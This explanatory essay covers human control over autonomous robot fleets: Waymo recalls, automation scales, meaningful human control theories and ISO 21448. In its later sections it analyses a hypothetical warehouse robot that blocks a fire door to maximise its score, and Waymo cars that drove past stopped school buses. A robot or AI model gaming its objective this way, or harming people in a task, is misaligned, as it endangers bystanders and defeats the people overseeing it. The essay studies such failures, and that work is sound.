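# Human control over autonomous robots and the risk of errors repeated across whole fleets

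## Robots that work out their own actions, and fleets that share one program

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions toward a goal. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind, but others carry shelves around warehouses, deliver food along pavements or, in small numbers so far, walk on two legs and do chores. A semi-autonomous robot chooses some of its actions and leaves the rest to a person, or asks a person when it is unsure. Companies usually run hundreds or thousands of robots with the same control software, the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Robots that share this program, or depend on the same operator, make up a fleet. If the program chooses badly in some situation, every robot that meets that situation can make the same bad choice.

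### A goal instead of a list of steps

Suppose fallen boxes block an aisle in a warehouse. An older kind of machine repeats fixed steps: drive four metres forward, lower the forks, lift, reverse, turn left, set down. This works as long as the boxes lie where the programmer assumed. If they have slid half a metre to the side, the forks lift nothing and the machine finishes the routine anyway.

A goal-directed robot gets the instruction "clear the aisle" and little else. It has to find the boxes with its cameras, estimate which ones it can lift, pick an order, choose somewhere to put them and plan a path there. After each move it has to look again, because the pile may have shifted. Nobody specified this sequence of actions in advance, and it may be different tomorrow.

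That flexibility is the reason to buy such a robot, but it also lets the robot clear the aisle by stacking the boxes in front of a fire door. Any shift manager would have said no, even though every motor and camera worked. This is an inappropriate decision, a choice that people with authority over the robot would reject given the facts, even though no part has failed.

Engineers have long distinguished between automated and autonomous machines. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor who once flew fighters for the US Navy, calls a system automated if it follows clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous sensor data, and autonomous if it generates alternatives and decides among them under uncertainty. Most real machines fall somewhere in between, and the same machine can be more autonomous at some times than at others. The essay's example is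 the Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone that is highly automated and uses a low level of autonomy only when it loses its link to its remote operators and lands itself at an emergency airfield.

### How one program gets into every unit

Engineers write part of a robot's control software by hand, such as a rule that caps its speed, and train the rest on data. To teach a program to recognise a school bus, they collect many images, each labelled with what it shows. The program guesses what an image shows, and a training procedure compares the guess with the label and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next guess closer. After enough rounds, the engineers freeze the numbers. No line of the finished program defines a school bus, so engineers learn how the program behaves mostly by testing it.

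Testing does not catch every error. *Technology and Society* (2019) argues that engineers cannot predict when an image-recognition program will misidentify what it sees, and gives the example of a program shown a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in normal and unusual poses. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but training data still contains few examples of rare events. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo as still meeting new situations that they have "no script to handle".

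The frozen numbers and the handwritten code together form a release, and the operator copies that release to the whole fleet. Individual robots do not usually go on learning by themselves in the field. They send recordings back, engineers retrain and retest the program centrally, and the next release goes out over the network. Careful operators use a staged release: a few robots get the new software first, and the rest get it only if no serious fault appears. For Waymo the logistics are easy. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, Waymo owned every vehicle that the recall covered and had already put the new software on all of them. No customer had to bring a car to a garage. (A recall is a formal, published correction of a safety defect, and for software it may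 consist of nothing more than an update.)

How long an update takes depends on what it changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the hazard and slowed the car, but still let it drive into the water. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* (2026), Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as a stopgap, and all 3,791 affected vehicles had the change by that day.

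A correction to how the cars respond to police hand signals took far longer. The update began in mid-September 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), and finished about seven weeks later, on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Telling cars where not to go is probably easier than teaching them to behave differently once they are there.

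An update that reaches every car may not fix the fault. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that Waymo had updated its entire fleet by November 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, and that the regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked.

### Where a robot may act by itself

The stopgap after the San Antonio flood changed the operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a robot is approved to act on its own. Engineers who work on automated driving call it the operational design domain. A robot can be fully autonomous inside its domain but have no permission to move outside it.

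People can shrink the domain without rewriting the control software. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones. The Straits Times reports that the company then halted freeway driving across the United States. Service on city streets continued as normal, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

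This tool's weakness is that a domain excludes only the conditions somebody thought to exclude. The flooded road in San Antonio and the closed freeway lanes in California were inside Waymo's domain when its cars drove into them.

### What each level of automation leaves to people

Engineers have tried to grade the middle ground between a hand tool and a robot that needs no one. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a ten-step scale that later writers have reworded slightly. For the boxes in the aisle it runs like this:

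1. The worker makes every decision and does all the work.
2. The computer lists all the ways to clear the aisle, and the worker picks one.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few, and the worker picks one.
4. The computer recommends a single plan, which the worker may ignore.
5. The computer carries out its plan if the worker approves.
6. The computer gives the worker a limited time to veto the plan, then goes ahead.
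7. The computer acts and afterwards always informs the worker.
8. The computer acts and informs the worker only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the worker.
10. The computer acts without regard to the worker.

The change from step 5 to step 6 matters more than it looks, because a robot at step 5 waits if the worker is away, whereas a robot at step 6 goes ahead.

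The usual scale of automation for road vehicles comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its six levels differ by who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | All of the driving |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The rest of the driving |
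| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving inside its operating domain | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving inside its domain and reaches a safe state without help | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a human driver could | Chooses the destination |

A safe state is the condition a robot should enter when it cannot continue, such as being stopped at the roadside. Waymo's taxis are at level 4. Many cars sold to the public have level 2 features, and their drivers remain responsible for everything the car does, even if they hardly touch the wheel.

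Both scales describe one machine and one person. They do not measure how many robots one person oversees. Nor do they measure ultimate human control, which is people's authority and practical ability to set a robot's goals and limits, to stop it, and to change or withdraw it. People may have firm control of this kind over a level 4 taxi, or hardly any.

### How large the fleets are, and who still helps them

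Waymo's recall filings give unusually good counts of its fleet, because a defect in shared software tends to affect every car that runs it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company listed 1,212 driving systems with software older than its release of 7 November 2024, and estimated that all of them had the defect. A letter from NHTSA (2026) put the number at 3,791 in May 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a figure of 4,488 for the end of November, covering all of the company's driverless vehicles. The number had grown nearly fourfold in about two years.

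Dimauro (2026) first reported, in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, that Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* attributes the plan to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Waymo looks unlikely to meet an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, since it would have to add about 3,500 cars in the six weeks after its November filings.

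The cars are concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, down to a few dozen in Denver. A local storm or power cut can therefore affect hundreds of identical cars at once. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million rides would occur in the state more than once a month on average.

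Tesla's numbers are harder to interpret. On 11 November 2026, the public register of automated vehicles in Texas listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo cars, according to *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) on the French fan site Tesla Mag. The site warns that a registered car may not be in service and that the register does not record whether a safety employee rides along. The Waymo figure supports the first warning, because Bloomberg's estimates for Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio two months earlier add up to roughly 500 cars, and growth alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The register therefore cannot show how many of Tesla's 1,302 cars drive without an employee on board.

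Waymo's driverless taxis are autonomous robots with people on call to help them. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that a bigger fleet will also need more "teleoperators". The term is misleading here because it suggests someone steering from a desk. Waymo describes its arrangement as remote assistance, in which the car sends a question over the network, a person answers it or suggests a path, and the car keeps doing the driving.

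Outside the taxi business, published fleet sizes come mostly from the companies themselves. Amazon announced in the summer of 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, making its fleet far larger than any taxi fleet. Most of these robots move shelves or packages without a human choosing each move, but they work on floors Amazon designed for them, and shared software coordinates their traffic. Starship Technologies reported in late 2025 that it had more than 2,700 six-wheeled delivery robots. They drive themselves for most of a trip, and staff can step in remotely.

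There is no comparable count of humanoid robots. Makers announce how many they have built or shipped, but a shipped humanoid may be doing a job, in a research laboratory or performing at a trade fair. Many are semi-autonomous at best. When 1X opened orders for its household humanoid Neo in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could remotely operate the robot for chores it had not yet learned. A video of a humanoid folding laundry is weak evidence of autonomy unless the maker says whether a person was controlling it.

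### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Autonomous fleets raise concern because their robots act quickly and in large numbers. A driverless taxi chooses a lane in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone at headquarters to review the choice first. If only one car ran the software, a mistake would be confined to that car, but when thousands run the same release, a situation that misleads one can mislead the others wherever it recurs. People may learn of the error only from its consequences.

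Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), addressed the problem of speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but pointed out that they might understand it only long after the machine had finished. A working off switch does not solve this, because with a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal tells him where his limbs are. He concluded that people who cannot interfere in time had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want.

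Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in the journal *Science* that September. Samuel had written the checkers program at IBM that Wiener used as evidence that machines can outplay their makers. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his concern with automation almost paranoid.

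Samuel had a good case on the question of will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having one. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. Only the people in this example have intentions. Samuel's principle that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in is also less comforting for a fleet than for the single computers he had in mind, because a mistake that somebody puts in once can come out of every copy.

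## What it means for humans to have ultimate control

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory chose his machine's purpose and could have switched it off at any time, but it still ruined him. Whether he was in control depends on the meaning of "control", a word that people who write about robots use for at least five arrangements.

### Five arrangements that go by the name of control

People can control the warehouse robot at its blocked aisle in several ways. A worker can operate it with a joystick, steering every movement. She can approve each action beforehand (roughly step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or watch and veto actions (roughly step 6). She can also set goals and limits in advance, such as clearing the aisle by morning and keeping away from the fire door, and then go home. Somebody, usually not the worker, can also change the robot by rewriting its software or narrowing its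 operating domain, or withdraw it from the floor.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, notes that surgical robots usually follow the surgeon's hands directly, which leaves little doubt about who is responsible for the result. For weapons, Calvert cites three terms from Amoroso and Tamburrini: "denied autonomy", when a human controls every critical event; "supervised autonomy", when humans monitor the weapon throughout and step in if necessary; and "boxed autonomy", when a human confines the weapon to set bounds. These correspond roughly to approval, veto and limits set in advance. None of them covers the power to change or withdraw the machine, which is the power that matters most for a fleet.

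Ultimate control means having the last word over robots, including over what control other people have. It does not require operating a robot, approving its actions or watching it live, because someone higher up can take those roles away. For example, a company can give its workers a button to approve a robot's actions and later remove it with a software update, which the workers cannot use the button to block. Waymo and the agencies that license it have ultimate control over thousands of taxis in this sense, although nobody at either approves individual lane changes.

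People with ultimate control over a robot may still correct it too late to prevent harm. They may therefore reasonably want to approve irreversible actions, such as firing a missile, beforehand as well. The debate about "meaningful" control began with this demand.

### A demand about single attacks

The demand appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons. The British government had just promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The paper compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence note on military doctrine. The note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal if the controlling system took proper account of the rules of war. If the promise and the note were both accurate, "human control" could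 mean almost anything.

Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements:

- Information: operators and planners must know the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- Action: a human must take a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

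Article 36 argued that setting limits in advance is not enough, because every weapon anyone envisages would have some parameters set by a human. Two months later, a British minister offered such human involvement as reassurance, telling the House of Commons that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that there was "always a person involved in setting the parameters" (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

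Much of this disagreement is about how tight the parameters are. Article 36 acknowledged that some ships already carry automatic anti-missile systems. People who consider these lawful point out that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and decides where and for how long the system runs. Article 36 complained that the ministry's note gave no guidance on how narrow such bounds must be. The complaint was fair because a gun defending one ship for ten minutes and a drone searching for targets over a city for a day could both be operating within parameters set by a human.

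Nobody could run a driverless taxi fleet by Article 36's 2013 standard. Under that standard, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration, and a driverless taxi faces situations that need timely consideration all day. A person who had to start each manoeuvre with a positive action would be driving the taxi. The idea could not apply to robots in general until someone explained what makes control meaningful when no human decides the individual case.

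### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. That person may be able to influence only an unimportant part of what happens, may lack information or options, or may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances. They base their alternative on the theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

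Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes like any other event. To decide whether someone is responsible, compatibilists ask what sort of process led to the action, and part of that process could run through a machine. If responsibility instead required a special human power to choose free of all causes, handing a decision to a machine might end that person's responsibility for it.

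On their theory, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the process behind it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations, a strong reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street and agrees that she ought to help, but cannot leave the house, fails this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her own way of deciding and cannot blame it afterwards, whereas someone who is brainwashed has not chosen the process behind her actions.

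Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the robot. Responsiveness to reasons becomes their tracking condition: the whole system of people and machines must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. To say what "respond" means, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A military system that detects children near a target has to pass two tests of this form:

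- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

The system's behaviour must then change in line with what its users have reason to do about the children.

A good record does not show that a system passes such tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image program that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it relied on the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a warehouse robot that has never blocked a fire door may have learned to keep the door clear, or blocking it may never have been convenient. Thousands of nights without a blocked door would not show which explanation is right. Since no system responds correctly every time, they also accept that people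 will have to decide how much reliability is enough.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which the two philosophers explain with the case of a drunk driver. When he crashes, he can barely control the car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice, and responsibility for a robot's actions may also trace back to another person. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

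Because the same person must both understand a weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use, a weapon can be outside meaningful human control even when everyone has acted in good faith. For example, the programmers might know the weapon's limits well but assume that responsibility for its use lies with the commanders, who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. A company that runs delivery robots could easily end up in the same position if its engineers know where the software is weak but its head of operations does not.

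Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who uses a weapon because he knows it cannot obey the laws of war still has it under meaningful human control, because it responds to his reasons and the crime can be traced to him. Better control also does not always require a better robot. A car that cannot cope safely with cyclists can still satisfy the tracking condition if it drives in separate lanes with no cyclists.

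Neither condition mentions an off switch or an update. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing calls for people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, but a robot that nobody could recall might technically satisfy both conditions as long as the world stayed the way its designers expected. Meaningful control and ultimate control therefore overlap but are not the same, because someone can have the power to withdraw a robot without understanding it, and people can still understand and answer for a robot after losing that power.

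### Which reasons, and whose

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a robot to track human reasons but leave open whose. The reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator instead of the person using the machine. They suggest that a driverless car should follow the traffic rules and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but need not adopt a particular driver's own interpretation of either.

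In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the word "reasons" can refer to two things. A motivating reason is a state of mind, namely the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If someone takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, and the sky stays clear all day, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp found that researchers who tried to put the tracking condition into practice had mostly built on intentions and plans, which are states of mind.

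He thinks they chose wrongly, and his argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. A drug addict acts on plenty of motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. If meaningful human control takes its credibility from that theory, a robot has to respond to facts as well. For example, a passenger may want a taxi to take the short way home without knowing that the road is under water. The taxi would drive into the flood if it tracked her intention, but it would take another road if it tracked the facts.

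Proponents of the framework want tracking to help show who is responsible, on the principle that the people whose reasons a system follows are the people in control of it. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that reasons do not belong to anyone in particular. If driving into deep water would hurt someone, the passenger, the engineer and the remote assistant all have that reason not to do it. The taxi's response to this reason therefore does not indicate who was in control.

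Veluwenkamp describes three responses to this problem. Proponents can deny that reasons are shared in this way, and so give up a large family of moral theories. They can appeal to motivating reasons instead, and look for support somewhere other than Fischer and Ravizza. Or they can let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible. This third response looks right for a fleet, because everyone has the same reason to keep taxis out of floods, and the useful question after an accident is who understood the software and had accepted responsibility for it. But it does not settle what a robot should do when people's interests conflict, as when a passenger is in a hurry and a cyclist wants more room.

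### Attempts to turn the definition into requirements

An engineer building a robot cannot do much with the requirement to "respond to the relevant moral reasons". In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, proposed four properties that a team could design for.

The system should have an explicit moral operating domain, which covers where it ought to work as well as where it can. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but isn't meant to be. Designers can enforce physical boundaries with tools such as geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a mapped area. The group concedes that moral boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about them.

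The person and the machine should also have compatible models of the situation and of each other's abilities. For example, nobody steers if the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software assigns control to the driver.

The third property concerns power. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

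The group took this ordering from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on humans and machines. It gives a quick way to spot a scapegoat, someone who has to take the blame for a robot they had no permission, time or information to correct.

Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to human decisions. Whoever makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it. In practice, this means keeping logs. The group admits that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

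Several newer works try to make the standard easier to apply. Calvert sorts everyone with influence over a robot by their distance from its operation. Users and remote supervisors are closest, followed by designers and trainers, then regulators and society. He counts a software update from the maker as a form of human control and calls it "explicit distal updating", so his account, unlike the 2018 conditions, explicitly covers the power to change a whole fleet. He leaves the hardest part, getting the software to respond to human reasons, to the engineers of each system.

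Calvert also answers an objection by Cummings, a critic of the standard. She argued in 2019 that people make mistakes when they work with automation and that machines already do some tasks better, so authorities should certify machines for those tasks instead of insisting on human control. Calvert replies that a certifier is also a human in the chain, so certification belongs under tracing. This reply defends the concept by broadening it. If a signature on a certificate still counts towards human control years later, almost every licensed robot will meet the standard.

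Researchers have barely begun to measure meaningful human control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. On every automated run, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. In one version, the driver and the automation both pushed on the wheel throughout. In the other, a light push gave the driver full control, and the automation took over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second. After each run, the drivers rated statements based on the four properties, such as whether they had enough control and whether the car had understood their intentions.

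The more forcefully the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. Drivers also reported less control when the wheel resisted them and more when it gently nudged them in the direction they wanted to go. George and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since all 24 drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community of one university. The ratings also measure the feeling of control, which a driver can have in a car that is about to fail, so a high score would not show that the car meets the tracking condition.

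Calvert and most of George's team also work at Delft, so the theory, its best-known internal criticism, the engineering version and this early test all come from one university. Some researchers elsewhere would rather replace the standard. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, argues that it is paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet a requirement of human control, and proposes "command" instead. The paper defines meaningful human control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator. Its objection has some force against approval and vetoes, but much less against the 2018 account, which allows the controlling human to be far away and to have acted long beforehand.

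Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from people's goals instead of from the machine. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, they remark, so power over things is not what people finally care about. To be in control, on this view, people need four things:

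1. They must be able to set goals and to change them later.
2. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
3. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

By this definition, the bottle manufacturer had lost control even though his machine followed his instructions perfectly. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, as when a thousand taxis stop in the street at once and neither the passengers nor the company get what they set out to get. The definition is so broad that bad weather could cause a loss of control, which makes it a poor basis for a legal rule. It is more useful because it always defines control relative to someone and to some level, so one group may have control while another has lost it.

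### Four cases

Suppose an operator approves 400 of a robot's suggestions in a shift and reads none of them. She takes the positive action that Article 36 asked for in 2013, but without the information. Article 36 (2015) later excluded cases like hers, saying that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. Nozick's kind of test explains why she lacks control. If the robot had proposed stacking the boxes against the fire door, she would have approved that too, so her approval has no bearing on what the robot does. If the robot still behaves well, the credit belongs to its designers.

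It is also hard to hold her responsible if nobody could have read 400 suggestions in the time. The manager who designed the job is more plausibly responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a similar case in an office, where a manager has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on a program's recommendations. Her button may even make matters worse by producing a record that looks like supervision. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that accountability becomes clear if people can prove that they met their reasonable obligations of control at the critical stage. A log of 400 approvals would pass for such proof unless those obligations include reading the suggestions.

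The definitions differ on whether humans control a well-designed robot that nobody watches. If the robot were a weapon, Article 36 would reject it, and so would Peter Asaro. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Asaro as insisting that a human decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They cite Roorda for the opposite view, that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before they release the weapon. They agree with Roorda that control can work from a distance, but they doubt that present-day commanders would understand such weapons well enough. A robot that moves shelves in a closed warehouse at night is a far easier case. If its designers understood it and it keeps away from the fire door for the right reasons, it can meet both the tracking and the tracing condition while nobody is watching.

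A robot can stop meeting its requirements without anyone noticing. If somebody moves a fire door during a renovation, the robot may go on protecting the old location. Chin and colleagues require a loop that keeps running, but in this case nobody is sensing what the robot does. Ultimate control therefore requires that someone find out fairly soon what the robot has been doing and be able to act on it, though nobody has to watch it live.

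An owner who can switch a robot off but cannot tell when to do so is like Wiener's patient with ataxia. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that final authority is not enough without ability, giving the example of a driver who may take over from an automated car at any time but has lost track of the traffic. The switch is still useful because it can end a failure once it becomes obvious, which limits how long the harm lasts. It does not make the owner responsible for everything that happened before then. How well supervisors with training perform when they have both a switch and a screen is a separate, empirical question.

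The last case is a fleet of household robots whose maker can change their behaviour overnight, while the families who own them cannot. Humans plainly control this fleet, because the maker sets its limits and can correct or disable every unit. The maker may well also satisfy both of the 2018 conditions, which do not require the user's reasons to come first. Calvert would classify the nightly update as human control from a distance. But Chin and colleagues say one has to ask who is in control and at what level. The family can tell the robot to tidy the kitchen, but only the maker can change what the robot counts as tidying.

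An overnight update can also undo the second of the four properties. Over several months, the family has learned what the robot does near the stove and around the baby. After the update, some of that knowledge is wrong, and they don't know which part. Under the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility, they should not be responsible for behaviour they could not foresee or refuse. The maker should be responsible, provided that someone there understands the new release and knows they will have to answer for it.

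Letting the families postpone an update or go back to the previous release would give them more control. This does no harm when the update changes a matter of taste, such as how the robot folds towels. But when it corrects a safety problem, robots whose owners refuse it keep a known fault, and the owners' visitors and neighbours share the risk without having had a say.

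## Inappropriate decisions by robots that work as designed

A household robot may need a safety update even though no part has broken and its software does what its makers intended. The makers may have intended the wrong thing or failed to anticipate a situation the robot encounters.

### Telling a bad decision from a breakdown or bad luck

Suppose a box falls on a worker's foot in a warehouse where robots carry boxes. The accident could have come about in several ways:

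- A motor in the gripper burned out. A part failed, and a technician can replace it.
- An engineer typed the gripping force in the wrong unit, so the gripper closed too weakly. The program contains a slip, which a colleague can find by comparing the code with the specification.
- The robot carried the box along an approved route, but a shelf with a hidden crack collapsed onto it. The choice of route was sound and the outcome was unlucky.
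- The robot lifted the box over the worker because that was the shortest path, and the bottom of the box gave way. Every part worked, and the code matched a specification that never mentioned carrying loads over people.

Only the last case involves an inappropriate decision. The shift manager would reject it based on the facts available when the robot chose, and would do so just as firmly if the box had held. Facts learned afterwards must be excluded, because otherwise the hidden crack would make a sound choice of route count as a bad one.

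### ISO 21448

Car engineers faced this problem when they began to fit driver-assistance systems. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It offers little guidance on an emergency brake that works as designed but stops the car hard on an empty road because its radar has detected a metal bridge ahead.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), in 2022. A vehicle is safe in this sense if it poses no unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because the intended function or its implementation is inadequate. The specification can be inadequate, as when nobody wrote down what the car should do at a bridge. Performance can also be inadequate, as when a camera meets its rated quality but cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun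 is then a "triggering condition", a circumstance that turns the inadequacy into dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road when the system still needs supervision.

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers first describe the function and its operating domain, look for hazards and triggering conditions, and then change the function or narrow the domain to address the known hazardous situations. They must also search for unknown hazardous situations, for example with long test drives and varied simulations, and keep watching for them after the vehicle goes on sale. Nobody can count unknown situations, so the decision to release a vehicle always depends partly on an argument that few dangerous ones remain.

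The standard leaves manufacturers to justify how much remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers only road vehicles and only physical harm to people. A taxi could comply with it and still refuse to pick up blind passengers, a decision that nearly everyone with authority over the taxi would reject.

### A goal that leaves something out

A warehouse owner wants an aisle cleared quickly. She gives her robot 10 points for each box it removes and subtracts 1 point for each minute it takes. With 12 boxes in the aisle, the robot's planning program compares two plans. Carrying the boxes to the storage bay takes 2 minutes per box and scores 120 − 24 = 96 points. Stacking them against the fire door takes half a minute per box and scores 120 − 6 = 114 points. The robot blocks the fire door because the score includes no penalty for doing so.

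The owner then subtracts 30 points for blocking the door. This works until a late delivery leaves 40 boxes in the aisle.

| Plan | 12 boxes, no penalty | 12 boxes, 30-point penalty | 40 boxes, 30-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bay | 96 | 96 | 320 |
| Fire door | 114 | 84 | 350 |

Each box stacked at the door saves a minute and a half, so the time saved outweighs the penalty once there are more than 20 boxes. The owner thought the penalty would prevent stacking there regardless of the number of boxes.

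She could instead have the planner reject every plan that blocks the door before it compares scores. This works for any number of boxes, but it does not protect the electrical cabinet or the first-aid station, which she also forgot to list. She could allow boxes only in marked places, but then the robot will have no permitted plan when those places are full, so it must be able to stop and ask.

Real omissions are often harder to see than a blocked door. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) points out that some blind people arrange their household objects carefully so that they can find them. A cleaning robot that moved everything somewhere "tidier" could get a perfect score for tidiness and leave its owner unable to find her keys. The paper also cites research by Wright on care for the elderly, where robots meant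 to reduce the staff's workload increased it.

### Two aims in the wrong order

A robot can have every relevant aim in its program and still rank them badly. Waymo's school-bus recall is the best-documented case.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and stay stopped until the bus turns off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. Waymo's software included this behaviour, along with features to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which Waymo defined to include public buses and school buses. Both aims are sensible, and earlier releases had included the priority-vehicle features without this problem.

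In its December 2025 recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After a car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus, the software would determine that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. The car would then drive on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

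No sensor had failed. In ISO 21448 terms, the specification was inadequate because it allowed courtesy to a bus to take priority over the duty to wait for it, and the new predictions created the triggering condition. Engineers who tested the courtesy features and the prediction method separately could easily have missed this problem.

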